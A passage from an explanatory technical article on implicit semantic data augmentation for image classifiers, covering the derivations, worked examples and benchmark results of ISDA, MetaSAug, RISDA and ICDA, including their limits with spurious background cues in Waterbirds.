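The direct way to train on such shifts is to draw $M$ augmented vectors $h_i^1, \dots, h_i^M$ for each of the $N$ training examples and average the cross-entropy loss over all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_M = -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,m} \log \frac{e^{w_{y_i}^\top h_i^m + b_{y_i}}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h_i^m + b_j}}$$

Feature vectors have many entries, so a few random shifts cover the possibilities poorly, while a large $M$ makes training slow. Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by letting $M$ go to infinity. For each example, the average over the $M$ shifts then becomes an expected value over the random vector $\tilde h_i$:

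$$\mathcal{L}_\infty = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{w_{y_i}^\top \tilde h_i + b_{y_i}}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top \tilde h_i + b_j}}\right]$$

To simplify this, take one example and drop the index $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top turns the loss into the logarithm of a sum:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\log \sum_j e^{(w_j - w_y)^\top \tilde h + b_j - b_y}\right]$$

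This expected value has no simple formula because the logarithm is outside the sum. Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound. For a concave function such as the logarithm, the average of the function is never more than the function of the average, so $\mathrm{E}[\log X] \le \log \mathrm{E}[X]$. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$\log \sum_j \mathrm{E}\left[e^{(w_j - w_y)^\top \tilde h + b_j - b_y}\right]$$

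Each exponent is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables plus a constant, so it is normal too. Its mean is $u_j - u_y$, the difference between the original logits, and its variance is $\lambda (w_j - w_y)^\top \Sigma_y (w_j - w_y)$. The moment-generating function of a normal variable $X$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ gives $\mathrm{E}[e^X] = e^{m + s^2/2}$. Applying this to every term of the sum gives

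$$\log \sum_j e^{u_j - u_y + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_j - w_y)^\top \Sigma_y (w_j - w_y)}$$

Rewriting this as a fraction and averaging over all examples produces the surrogate loss:

$$\overline{\mathcal{L}}_\infty = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N -\log \frac{e^{u_{i,y_i}}}{\sum_j e^{u_{i,j} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_j - w_{y_i})^\top \Sigma_{y_i} (w_j - w_{y_i})}}$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a nonnegative term added to the logit of each wrong class. The term is zero for the true class. The method doesn't need to sample random shifts, and it reduces to ordinary training when $\lambda$ is zero.

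The bound can be close or loose. In the dog and drake example, the class weight vectors were (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "drake", so the drake vector minus the dog vector is (−2, 2). Suppose that among dogs the body-shape feature has variance 0.25, the scene feature has variance 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the logit difference is then $4 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the drake logit rises by 0.75.

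| Photograph | Ordinary loss | Exact average over shifts | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 0.0025 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Dog in water | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.91 |

The bound is almost exact for the dog on grass, which the classifier confidently gets right. For the dog in water, most of the increase comes from the bound rather than the shifts.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Deep Networks with Semantic Data Augmentation*, a longer account of ISDA, checked the bound on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They estimated the exact value from 1,000 random samples during training and found the bound very close to it. This may be because a network that has nearly fitted its training set is confident about most of it. Training on explicitly drawn shifts also gave results closer to ISDA's as the number of shifts increased.

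### What the added term penalises

The quantity $(w_j - w_y)^\top \Sigma_y (w_j - w_y)$ is the variance, across examples of class $y$, of the difference between the logits of classes $j$ and $y$. It is large when the last layer separates the two classes by features that vary a lot within class $y$, so the loss penalises weight on those features. In the example above, setting both scene weights to zero would lower the added term from 0.75 to 0.25.

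The vector $w_j - w_y$ is perpendicular to the boundary between classes $j$ and $y$. Zhou and colleagues prove that the added term measures how much class $y$ spreads out along this direction. Using a first-order approximation of the loss, they also show that the penalty is proportional to the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class, so it matters most for examples near or beyond the boundary.

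Zhou and colleagues conclude that ISDA makes classes more compact, but this effect is indirect. ISDA directly affects the last-layer weights, because the gradient formulas in the 2019 paper treat the covariance matrices as constants. The features become more compact only as the network adapts to the changed weights and losses.

### Accuracy and cost

ISDA made many standard image classifiers slightly more accurate. The table shows some test errors from the two ISDA papers. AutoAugment finds good combinations of ordinary image changes, such as rotations and colour shifts.

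| Dataset | Network | Error without ISDA | Error with ISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-BC-121 | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 28.67% | 27.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 18.53% | 17.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 with AutoAugment | 16.60% | 15.62% |

On CIFAR-100, ISDA's gain was larger with AutoAugment than without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary augmentation leads to better features, which makes shifts in feature space more reliable. Dropout, a much older technique that switches off random neurons during training, did slightly better than ISDA when each was used alone with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Dropout's error was 27.11%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 26.35%.

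Wang and colleagues tested whether the class covariances matter by replacing them with simpler matrices. The identity matrix, which shifts features equally in all directions, barely reduced the error on CIFAR-100, from 18.58% without augmentation to 18.53%. One covariance matrix shared by all classes gave 18.29%, and a separate matrix for each class, as in ISDA, gave 17.98%. This supports the idea that the shifts should follow the variation of each class. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the error was 3.63% with the identity matrix and 3.58% with ISDA, a difference well within the variation between runs.

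On CIFAR-100, ISDA worked well with $\lambda_0$ between 0.25 and 1, but did slightly worse than ordinary training at $\lambda_0 = 10$. It increased training time by 5% to 8% on ImageNet and by 1% to 12% on CIFAR, and it adds no computation at inference. On ImageNet, the full covariance matrices did not fit in GPU memory, so Wang and colleagues kept only the diagonals.

All these test sets resemble their training sets, so the results show that ISDA reduces ordinary errors but not whether it helps when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

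### Classes with few examples

ISDA depends on a good estimate of each class's covariance, and rare classes have too few images for one. A covariance matrix computed from $n$ feature vectors has variance in at most $n-1$ directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so in a version where the most common class is 200 times as large as the rarest, the rarest has two or three images. Random crops of those images add some variation, but not new poses or backgrounds.

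Li, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *MetaSAug*, adjust the covariances using a reference set with equal numbers from each class. After a period of ordinary training, each step has three parts:

1. A trial update changes the classifier's weights to reduce the surrogate loss, using the current covariances and giving more weight to examples of rare classes.
2. The updated classifier's ordinary cross-entropy loss on the reference set shows how good those covariances were, and a gradient step changes them to reduce that loss.
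3. The classifier returns to its weights from before the trial, and the real update uses the new covariances.

In the rarest class of an unbalanced CIFAR-10, ISDA's estimated covariance had far more variance in one direction than in any other, so the shifts were all similar. Tuning spread the variance more evenly. With the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, tuning lowered the error from 21.68% to 19.46%. Removing the class weights raised it to 25.96%, so they contributed more than the tuning did.

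The reference set also provides new information. It had ten images per class on CIFAR and on ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced version of ImageNet. The rarest class in ImageNet-LT has five training images, half as many as it has in the reference set.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Imagine by Reasoning*, borrow variation from similar classes instead. Someone who has seen only perched kingfishers can imagine one in flight after seeing a parrot fly. Their method, RISDA, first trains a classifier in the ordinary way and counts its mistakes. Let $\varepsilon_{c,j}$ be the share of training examples of class $c$ that it labels $j$. The borrowed covariance and mean for class $c$ are

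$$\Sigma_c^r = \sum_{j \ne c} \varepsilon_{c,j}\Sigma_j \qquad \mu_c^r = \sum_j \varepsilon_{c,j}\mu_j$$

If the classifier labels 30% of kingfishers "parrot" and 10% "sparrow", the borrowed covariance is 0.3 times that of parrots plus 0.1 times that of sparrows. The sum for the mean also includes the class itself. Augmented features then have the distribution

$$\tilde h \sim \mathcal{N}\left(h + \alpha\mu_y^r,\; \beta(\Sigma_y + \Sigma_y^r)\right)$$

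where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two parts. The mean of the shift is no longer zero, so the derivation above now raises the logit of a wrong class $j$ by

$$\alpha(w_j - w_y)^\top\mu_y^r + \frac{\beta}{2}(w_j - w_y)^\top(\Sigma_y + \Sigma_y^r)(w_j - w_y)$$

Chen and colleagues compare these methods on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-100. The column headings give the ratio between the largest and smallest class.

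| Method | Error at 200:1 | Error at 100:1 | Error at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.30% | 61.54% | 44.27% |
| ISDA | 64.48% | 58.65% | 42.84% |
| ISDA with class weights | 56.97% | 51.09% | 38.43% |
| MetaSAug | 60.06% | 53.13% | 38.27% |
| RISDA | 55.24% | 49.84% | 37.62% |

RISDA also includes class weights, so the fairest comparison is with the weighted version of ISDA. In that comparison, borrowing accounts for a reduction of 1.7 points at 200:1 and 0.8 points at 10:1, much less than the class weights account for.

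Differences between implementations also affect the results. MetaSAug is essentially weighted ISDA with tuned covariances, yet it does worse than weighted ISDA in two of the three columns. Chen and colleagues took the MetaSAug figures from its original paper but ran weighted ISDA themselves. Zhou and colleagues report an error of 62.6% for plain ISDA at 100:1, four points higher than in this table.

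On ImageNet-LT, RISDA had an error rate of 49.31%, compared with 52.61% for MetaSAug. Chen and colleagues borrowed only covariances in this experiment because memory was limited, so the result is not evidence that borrowing class means reduces error.

### Waterbirds rarely vary in their background

For a spurious cue, the trouble is that a class varies little in exactly the attribute that needs to change. Suppose land and water backgrounds are a distance $d$ apart in feature space, and a fraction $p$ of a class is on land. Ignoring differences among land scenes and among water scenes, the variance of the class along the background direction is

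$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of 1,113 waterbirds are on land, so $p$ is about 0.05 and the variance is about $0.048\,d^2$. If half the waterbirds were on land, the variance would be $0.25\,d^2$, about five times as much.

ISDA's random shifts therefore rarely change a waterbird's background from water to land in feature space. With $\lambda = 1$, about 1 in 44 shifts would move a waterbird on water the full distance to land if the class had equal numbers of water and land backgrounds. With the actual proportions, only about 1 in 420,000 would.

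The surrogate loss shows the same weakness without any sampling. Suppose changing the background from water to land raises the landbird logit by 4 relative to the waterbird logit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, and with the background uncorrelated with the bird's other features, this adds 1.0 to the landbird logit if the waterbird class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, but only 0.19 in the actual class. If every waterbird were on water, it would add nothing. The penalty for using the background therefore shrinks as the spurious correlation gets stronger.

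Increasing $\lambda$ fivefold would make up for the missing background variance, but it would also increase every other shift, including those in directions that matter for telling the classes apart. The waterbirds that Sagawa and colleagues chose include pelicans, puffins and mallards, which have very different shapes. If shape varies more than background within the class, the loss penalises weight on shape more heavily than the same weight on background.

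Zhou and colleagues write that this kind of implicit augmentation can't help overcome spurious associations. The calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, because some penalty remains as long as the class has exceptions.

MetaSAug could increase the background variance, but only if its reference set contains enough exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. Li and colleagues balanced their reference sets only by class. A random sample of ten waterbirds from the training set would have a 60% chance of including none on land. The Waterbirds validation set would be a better choice, since *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 133 waterbirds on each background there.

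Borrowing another class's covariance, as RISDA does, wouldn't help much either, because landbirds are nearly all on land and so vary as little in background as waterbirds do. The landbird mean is more useful because it lies about 95% of the way from water to land, while the waterbird mean lies only 5% of the way. A shift that uses the landbird mean can therefore supply the land background that the waterbird covariance lacks.

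RISDA uses the feature means of other classes, but it weights them in proportion to the network's mistakes on the training set, so the weights are zero once a network has fitted Waterbirds perfectly. It also applies the same average shift to every example in a class, whereas counterfactual feature augmentation chooses the other classes separately for each example.

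## How does counterfactual feature augmentation use the statistics of other classes?

Zhou and colleagues introduced counterfactual feature augmentation in 2023 with Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation (ICDA). ICDA takes its shifts from the means and covariances of the wrong classes that each example resembles. If it shifts the feature vector of a dog in water further towards drakes and keeps the label "dog", the last layer has to rely less on whatever the shift changed. Like ISDA, ICDA changes the loss instead of drawing shifted vectors. It needs class labels but no labels for backgrounds or other spurious attributes.

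### The augmentation rule

Take an example $i$ with feature vector $h_i$ and true class $y$. For each wrong class $c$, ICDA defines a separate distribution of augmented vectors, all with the label $y$:

$$\tilde h_{i,c} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(h_i + \lambda\alpha_{i,c}\mu_c,\; \lambda(\Sigma_y + \alpha_{i,c}\Sigma_c)\right)$$

As in ISDA, $\lambda$ is the overall augmentation strength. The number $\alpha_{i,c}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely this example is tied to class $c$. (This $\alpha$ and the $\beta$ below are unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in RISDA.) The mean $\mu_c$ moves every copy in the same direction, and the two covariances scatter the copies around their new centre. When $\alpha_{i,c}$ is zero, only ISDA's random shifts remain.

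The number of copies also varies, in proportion to $\alpha_{i,c}/\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the share of training examples in class $y$. A dog with a strength of 0.4 for "drake" and 0.1 for "polar bear" gets four times as many copies shifted with drake statistics as with polar bear statistics. If dogs were ten times rarer, each dog would get ten times as many copies of both kinds.

The rule adds the mean of class $c$ to the feature vector rather than moving the vector towards it. Upchurch and colleagues' attribute vectors were differences between two averages, so whatever the two sets of faces shared cancelled out. Because ICDA subtracts nothing, adding the drake mean to a dog's feature vector also adds the drakes' body shape, and a large enough shift would give the vector a stronger water component than the average drake's.

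### Setting the strength for each example

Zhou and colleagues calculate the strengths from angles. If $\theta_{i,c}$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $c$, then

$$\alpha_{i,c} = \max(\cos\theta_{i,c},\, 0)$$

The strength for "drake" is therefore 0.196 for the dog in water and zero for the dog on grass, whose cosine is negative.

A further number, $\alpha_i$, measures how badly the example fits its own class:

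$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 - \cos\theta_{i,y}}{2}$$

It is 0 when the feature vector points in the same direction as the weights of the true class and 1 when it points in the opposite direction. It is 0.026 for the dog on grass and 0.598 for the dog in water.

Cosines ignore the lengths of the weight vectors, which can be an advantage when classes differ in size. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with two optimisers on unbalanced versions of CIFAR. Common classes had longer weight vectors when the optimiser was gradient descent with momentum, but not when it was Adam. A score based on raw logits would therefore depend partly on the optimiser and on class size.

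The main difference between ICDA and RISDA is that ICDA sets the strengths separately for each example. RISDA gives every dog the same mixture of other classes' statistics, but ICDA can use mostly drake statistics for a dog in a pond and mostly polar bear statistics for a white dog in snow.

Adding a mean also serves a different purpose in each method. Chen and colleagues added it to supply features that a picture might lack. For example, a kingfisher's beak has to be present in the features before a shift can change it from closed to open. In ICDA, the mean is supposed to supply the misleading attribute itself.

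ICDA increases $\lambda$ from zero to $\lambda_0$ during training, as ISDA does. Early in training, the cosines are as uninformative as the covariances, but they have little effect because the terms that contain them are still small. Zhou and colleagues recommend $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ as a starting point. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Dynamic Knowledge Transfer* (2025) uses a second network instead of a fixed formula to choose the strengths, because an example's correlations with wrong classes change during training.

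A more basic weakness of the cosine is that it doesn't distinguish between resemblance due to the background and resemblance due to the animal. The duck-shaped dog on grass has a strength of 0.316 for "drake", so ICDA treats it as more spuriously correlated than the dog in water.

### Two classes are a special case

The formula for $\alpha_{i,c}$ has an odd consequence on the four benchmarks described earlier, which all have only two classes. With two classes, each gradient step changes the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts. The vectors therefore become opposites, as in the dog and drake example, apart from their random starting values, which the usual penalty on large weights shrinks. An example then has a positive cosine with the wrong class only if it has a negative cosine with the right one. Unless the constants $b_c$ differ much, the classifier currently misclassifies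 such an example.

On Waterbirds, the statistics of the other class affect almost only the examples that the classifier currently gets wrong. A waterbird on water that is classified correctly has a strength of zero for "landbird", so ICDA never gives it a land background. A land background would weaken the link between waterbirds and water, but the waterbird covariance can hardly supply one. A waterbird on land that the classifier mistakes for a landbird does get the shift, but it already has a land background, and the shift moves it further in the same direction.

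Once the network fits the training set perfectly, the strengths fall to about zero for every example, as RISDA's weights do. This is less of a problem with three or more classes, because a correctly classified image of a dog in water can have positive cosines with both "dog" and "drake".

### From infinitely many copies to a formula

The derivation begins in the same way as ISDA's. Let $v_j = w_j - w_y$ be the weight vector of class $j$ minus that of the true class. As the number of copies goes to infinity, the average loss over all of them becomes

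$$\mathcal{L}_\infty = \frac{1}{\tilde N}\sum_i \sum_{c \ne y} \frac{\alpha_{i,c}}{\pi_y}\, \mathrm{E}\left[\log\sum_j e^{v_j^\top \tilde h_{i,c} + b_j - b_y}\right]$$

where $\tilde N$ is the sum of all the weights $\alpha_{i,c}/\pi_y$. Jensen's inequality moves the expected value inside the logarithm, and the moment-generating function of the normal distribution evaluates it. The only new element is that the shifts no longer have a mean of zero, so the exponents gain a term for the mean of class $c$. The expected value is at most

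$$\ell_{i,c} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{u_j - u_y + \lambda\alpha_{i,c} v_j^\top\mu_c + \frac{\lambda}{2}v_j^\top(\Sigma_y + \alpha_{i,c}\Sigma_c)v_j}\right)$$

The derivation so far gives a true upper bound on the average loss over the augmented features. Zhou and colleagues then depart from this bound in several steps.

In the bound, each $\ell_{i,c}$ has the weight $\alpha_{i,c}/\pi_y$. Zhou and colleagues remove the strength $\alpha_{i,c}$ from the weight and instead add $\beta\alpha_{i,c}$ to every exponent, where $\beta$ is a small constant. They do this because weights have little effect on a network that can fit its whole training set. Once the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some losses by ten changes little. Raising the logits of the wrong classes has a lasting effect, because the true class must then win by a larger margin to reach the same loss.

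The change also keeps examples whose strengths are all zero, such as the dog on grass, from dropping out of training. With the original weights, they would have no copies. Without the weights, they keep their ISDA loss. But the formula no longer averages over the copies in their original proportions, so copies shifted towards a class that the example doesn't resemble at all count as much as copies shifted towards the class it resembles most.

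**Merging the classes.** There are now $C-1$ separate losses for each example, one per wrong class, where $C$ is the number of classes. Zhou and colleagues combine them with a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a linear function of small changes in the logits. Under that approximation, the average of the losses equals the loss at the average change. Each strength therefore becomes

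$$\hat\alpha_{i,c} = \frac{\alpha_{i,c}}{C-1}$$

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so this step can lower the value but not raise it. The result is therefore no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on any quantity in the original derivation. With two classes, there is only one wrong class to average over, so the step changes nothing.

Zhou and colleagues change the result by hand in two ways to get a more effective loss. They replace the remaining weight, $1/\pi_y$, with a term for class frequency in the exponents, and they keep only one mean in each exponent. After the averaging, the exponent for "drake" contained the means of all the wrong classes, including polar bears. They drop the polar bear mean because they reason that it should favour neither dogs nor drakes, so its effect on the boundary between the two should be near zero.

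Without those means, the formula no longer corresponds to actual feature vectors. Any shift of a dog's features changes all its logits, so adding a snowy background would change the drake logit as well as the polar bear logit. The final formula uses the drake mean to change the drake logit and the polar bear mean to change the polar bear logit, and in general no single shift of the features would produce both changes.

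Zhou and colleagues also change how they compute $\alpha_i$ without saying so. In the derivation, $\alpha_i$ is the sum of the $\hat\alpha_{i,c}$, which is 0.196 for the dog in water. When they calculate the strengths directly, they use the formula with the true-class cosine, which gives 0.598.

### Where the class-frequency term comes from

The frequency term used alone is a method called logit adjustment. Menon and colleagues start from the balanced error, the average of the classes' error rates. If 99% of images show dogs and 1% show drakes, always answering "dog" gives an ordinary error of 1% but a balanced error of 50%.

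Choosing the class $y$ with the highest $P(x \mid y)$, the likelihood of the image $x$ under that class, minimizes balanced error. By Bayes' theorem, this likelihood is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/\pi_y$. Softmax turns logits into estimates of $P(y \mid x)$, so dividing by $\pi_y$ is equivalent to subtracting $\log\pi_y$ from each logit.

One can make that correction after ordinary training, or build it into the loss by adding $\log\pi_j$ to every logit during training and leaving it out at test time. The loss for one example is then

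$$-\log\frac{\pi_y e^{u_y}}{\sum_j \pi_j e^{u_j}} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq y}\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}e^{u_j - u_y}\right)$$

Unlike cross-entropy, the loss adds $\log(\pi_j/\pi_y)$ to the logit of each wrong class $j$, where $y$ is the true class and $\pi$ is class frequency. If drakes are ten times as common as dogs, the loss adds 2.30 to the drake logit when the network trains on a dog, and subtracts 2.30 from the dog logit when it trains on a drake.

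Menon and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the lowest balanced error, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Their theorem also covers a loss weighted by $1/\pi_y$ with no margin. Zhou and colleagues' substitution therefore has the same goal as the original class weights, and the two losses differ only in practice, when a network can fit every training example. The proof doesn't extend to ICDA as a whole, because ICDA's other terms depend on the individual example.

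Logit adjustment still performs well compared with newer methods for unbalanced classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) builds on Balanced Softmax, a closely related loss that includes the class frequencies in the softmax denominator. It also points out that common classes still produce more of the gradients if the mini-batches are unbalanced.

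On Waterbirds, logit adjustment raises the landbird logit by $\log(3682/1113)$, or 1.20, for every waterbird, a margin that is the same whether the bird is on land or water. The adjustment removes the effect of class size, which makes the two backgrounds about equally misleading, but it leaves the spurious correlation in place.

### The final loss

After all these steps, the loss for example $i$ is

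$$\ell_i = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{u_j - u_y + \phi_{i,j}}\right)$$

with

$$\phi_{i,j} = \frac{\lambda}{2}v_j^\top\left(\Sigma_y + \sum_{c\neq y}\hat\alpha_{i,c}\Sigma_c\right)v_j + \lambda\hat\alpha_{i,j}v_j^\top\mu_j + \log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y} + \beta\alpha_i$$

The covariance term penalises weight on features that vary within the true class or within the classes the example resembles. The mean term is large when the example resembles class $j$ and the last layer clearly separates the average member of class $j$ from class $y$. The frequency term helps rare classes, and $\beta\alpha_i$ sets a slightly stricter requirement for examples that fit their own class badly.

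If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are zero, only the frequency term remains, and the loss reduces to that of logit adjustment. If $\beta$ and all the $\alpha_{i,c}$ are zero and the classes are equally common, only the covariance of the true class remains, and the loss reduces to that of ISDA. If $\lambda$ is also zero, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

Dividing by $C-1$ has a large effect when there are many classes. With 100 classes, it shrinks the strength for the dog in water from 0.196 to 0.002, while the covariance of the true class keeps its full weight. The published formula is then close to ISDA with logit adjustment and a small extra margin, unless the class means lie very far from the boundaries. This shrinkage results from dropping the strength weights before averaging. With the original weights, a dog that resembled only drakes would have only drake-shifted copies, regardless of the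 number of classes.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report that ICDA did worse on CIFAR when they removed the other classes' means and covariances. This is hard to explain if the terms are so small in the 100-class version. It would make more sense if the experiments had used the strengths without the division.

The extra computation is modest. Wang and colleagues estimate that ISDA's loss takes about $C \times D^2$ operations per example for a feature vector with $D$ entries. ICDA also blends the covariance matrices of the other classes separately for each example, which takes roughly as many operations again. On CIFAR, training took 5% to 7% longer than with cross-entropy.

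### The dog in the water again

As in the ISDA calculation, $v_{drake}$ is (−2, 2), and the variance among dogs is 0.25 for body shape and 0.5 for the scene. Suppose also that the average drake has the feature vector (−2, 2), both variances among drakes are 0.25, and the two classes are equally common. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ have their recommended values, 0.5 and 0.1.

For the dog in water, the mean term is $0.5 \times 0.196 \times (4 + 4) = 0.78$. The dogs' covariance contributes 0.75, as it did in ISDA, and the drakes' covariance adds only $0.25 \times 0.196 \times 2 = 0.10$. The table gives the corresponding sums for all three dogs.

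| | Dog on grass | Dog in water | Duck-shaped dog on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake logit minus dog logit | −6 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs' covariance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drakes' covariance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Drakes' mean | 0 | 0.78 | 1.26 |
| Example term, $\beta\alpha_i$ | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Adjusted difference | −5.25 | 2.69 | 3.24 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.0025 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ISDA loss | 0.0052 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
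| ICDA loss | 0.0052 | 2.76 | 3.28 |

ICDA treats the dog on grass almost the same way ISDA does. For the dog in water, it raises the loss well above ISDA's, and nearly all of the difference comes from the drakes' mean. Their covariance adds little because drakes, like dogs, rarely appear in unusual scenes.

The loss is sensitive to the spread of the dogs' own features. If the scene variance among dogs were 1 instead of 0.5, the two covariance terms would total 1.35, the adjusted difference would be 3.19 and the loss would be 3.23. Class sizes can matter even more. If drakes were ten times as common as dogs, the frequency term would add 2.30 to the difference, more than all the other terms in the table combined.

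Without the example term, the surrogate loss for the dog in water is 2.70, while the exact average over the shifted features is 2.05. The shifts therefore account for a little over half of the rise from 1.31, and the rest comes from the looseness of the bound given by Jensen's inequality.

The gradient determines which weights change. Treating the means, covariances and strengths as constants, the gradient of the loss with respect to the drake weights is

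$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial w_{drake}} = \tilde q\left(h_i + \lambda\alpha_{i,drake}\,\mu_{drake} + \lambda(\Sigma_{dog} + \alpha_{i,drake}\Sigma_{drake})v_{drake}\right)$$

where $\tilde q$ is the probability of "drake" calculated from the adjusted difference. The gradient for the dog weights is the same with the opposite sign. For the dog in water, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the drake weights as follows:

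| Loss | Change in body-shape weight | Change in scene weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.73$\eta$ | −1.10$\eta$ |
| ICDA | −0.47$\eta$ | −2.10$\eta$ |

The drake weight on the scene starts at 1, so both losses reduce the classifier's reliance on the scene, ICDA almost twice as fast. The drake weight on body shape starts at −1, so both losses also strengthen the reliance on body shape. ICDA does this more slowly, because the drakes' mean contains a duck-like body as well as water, and because the covariance term penalises weight on body shape too. For this dog, ICDA still clearly shifts the classifier's reliance from the scene towards the body, as intended.

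For the duck-shaped dog on grass, however, ICDA does more harm than ordinary training. Ordinary training reduces the weight on body shape, the core attribute, by 0.73$\eta$ because body shape misled the classifier. ICDA reduces it by 1.58$\eta$, more than twice as much, though it also slightly lowers the reliance on the scene, which ordinary training would raise. The method helps overall only if wrong-class resemblances come mainly from spurious attributes. Whether they do depends on the dataset and can't be determined from the cosine.

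### Reading the loss as a set of penalties

Zhou and colleagues also explain ICDA without reference to augmented features. Using the Taylor approximation again, they write the loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty. Including a constant that they drop, the penalty for one example is

$$R_i = \sum_{c \neq y} q_c\left(\phi_{i,c} - \beta\alpha_i\right) + \beta\alpha_i(1 - q_y)$$

As in ISDA's penalty, the probability of the wrong class, $q_c$, multiplies every part of $\phi_{i,c}$. For the dog in water, the approximation correctly predicts that the loss will rise, but it underestimates the increase, giving 1.24 instead of 1.44.

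The covariance term favours compact classes, whereas ISDA's does so only for the true class. Zhou and colleagues argue that ISDA's version harms rare classes. A common class has more examples, so its total penalty is larger and its features become more compact, which increases its advantage over rare classes. ICDA's frequency term counteracts this. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, ICDA reduced the variance across boundaries involving an example's own class and across those between other classes. CIFAR-10 has no planted spurious correlation, though, so these results are evidence of compactness but provide little evidence about backgrounds.

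Zhou and colleagues prove that the mean term, $v_c^\top\mu_c$, is the distance from the mean of class $c$ to its boundary with class $y$, if $v_c$ has length 1 and the constants $b_c$ are ignored. Reducing this term moves the boundary towards the mean of class $c$, which leaves more room for class $y$. When a dog resembles a drake, the boundary shifts towards the drakes. Drakes that resemble dogs shift it back, so its final position depends on which class has more such examples and how strong the resemblances are.

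But training does not keep $v_c$ at length 1. In the dog and drake example, its length is 2.83, the distance from the drake mean to the boundary is also 2.83, and their product in the loss is 8. The network can lower this term by shrinking the weights without moving the boundary. When the $b_c$ are not zero, the product also depends on the origin of the feature space. Adding the same vector to every feature vector, and adjusting the $b_c$ to compensate, would change the penalty without changing any predictions.

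The last term is meant to give difficult examples a larger margin, which is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Zhou and colleagues found that training with ICDA left fewer correctly classified examples with a small margin than training with ISDA or RISDA. The last term is unlikely to have caused this alone, because with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_i$ at most 1, it changes a logit difference by at most 0.1, which multiplies the odds of a wrong class by at most 1.11.

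Part of the reason is the units. Some classifiers use cosines as class scores and multiply them by a fixed scale before the softmax. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* warns that a margin added to the cosine is not equivalent to the same margin added after scaling. With a scale of 30, a cosine margin of 0.1 would become a logit margin of 3. ICDA calculates $\alpha_i$ from a cosine but adds it to unscaled logits, so the same 0.1 has one thirtieth of that effect. Even so, Zhou and colleagues report that performance on CIFAR fell when they removed the term.

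## Can the augmentation be set for each example by learning?

ICDA's strengths change during training because they depend on the cosines between the features and the weights. But the formula that turns a cosine into a strength is fixed, and the same cosine can have different causes. A picture labelled "dog" whose features lie at a wide angle to the dog weights may show a dog in water or a drake mislabelled "dog". If it shows a drake, a larger margin for "dog" does harm.

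Zhou and colleagues handled this problem with a hand-written rule when they trained ICDA on images with wrong labels. If $\alpha_i$ reached 0.9, meaning that the angle between the example's features and the weights of the labelled class was at least 143 degrees, they reversed the sign of $\alpha_i$ so that the example needed a smaller margin instead of a larger one. A second network could learn such rules from data. Three methods do this, and they differ mainly in the feedback that trains the second network.

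### Ten signals and one strength

Meta-ICDA, a variant of ICDA from the same paper, replaces the formula for $\alpha_i$ with a small two-layer network. The network takes as input ten signals that describe how training is going for the example. The table gives their values for the three dogs, assuming that these are the whole dog class and that drakes are equally common.

| Signal | Dog on grass | Dog in water | Duck-shaped dog on grass |
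|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0025 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Margin (probability of the true class minus that of the likeliest wrong class) | 0.995 | −0.462 | −0.462 |
| Length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits | 0.0035 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Entropy of the predicted probabilities, in bits | 0.025 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Share of the training set in this class | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss of the class | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
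| Loss minus the class average | −0.874 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Margin minus the class average | 0.971 | −0.486 | −0.486 |
| Squared length of the class weight vector | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine with the weights of the true class | 0.949 | −0.196 | −0.316 |

The signals clearly separate the easy dog from the two difficult ones, the dog in water and the duck-shaped dog. But nine of the ten signals are identical for those two, and the tenth, the cosine, is as ambiguous here as in ICDA. A network can learn from these inputs how hard an example is, but they give it no direct evidence of a spurious attribute.

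### Learning from a reference set

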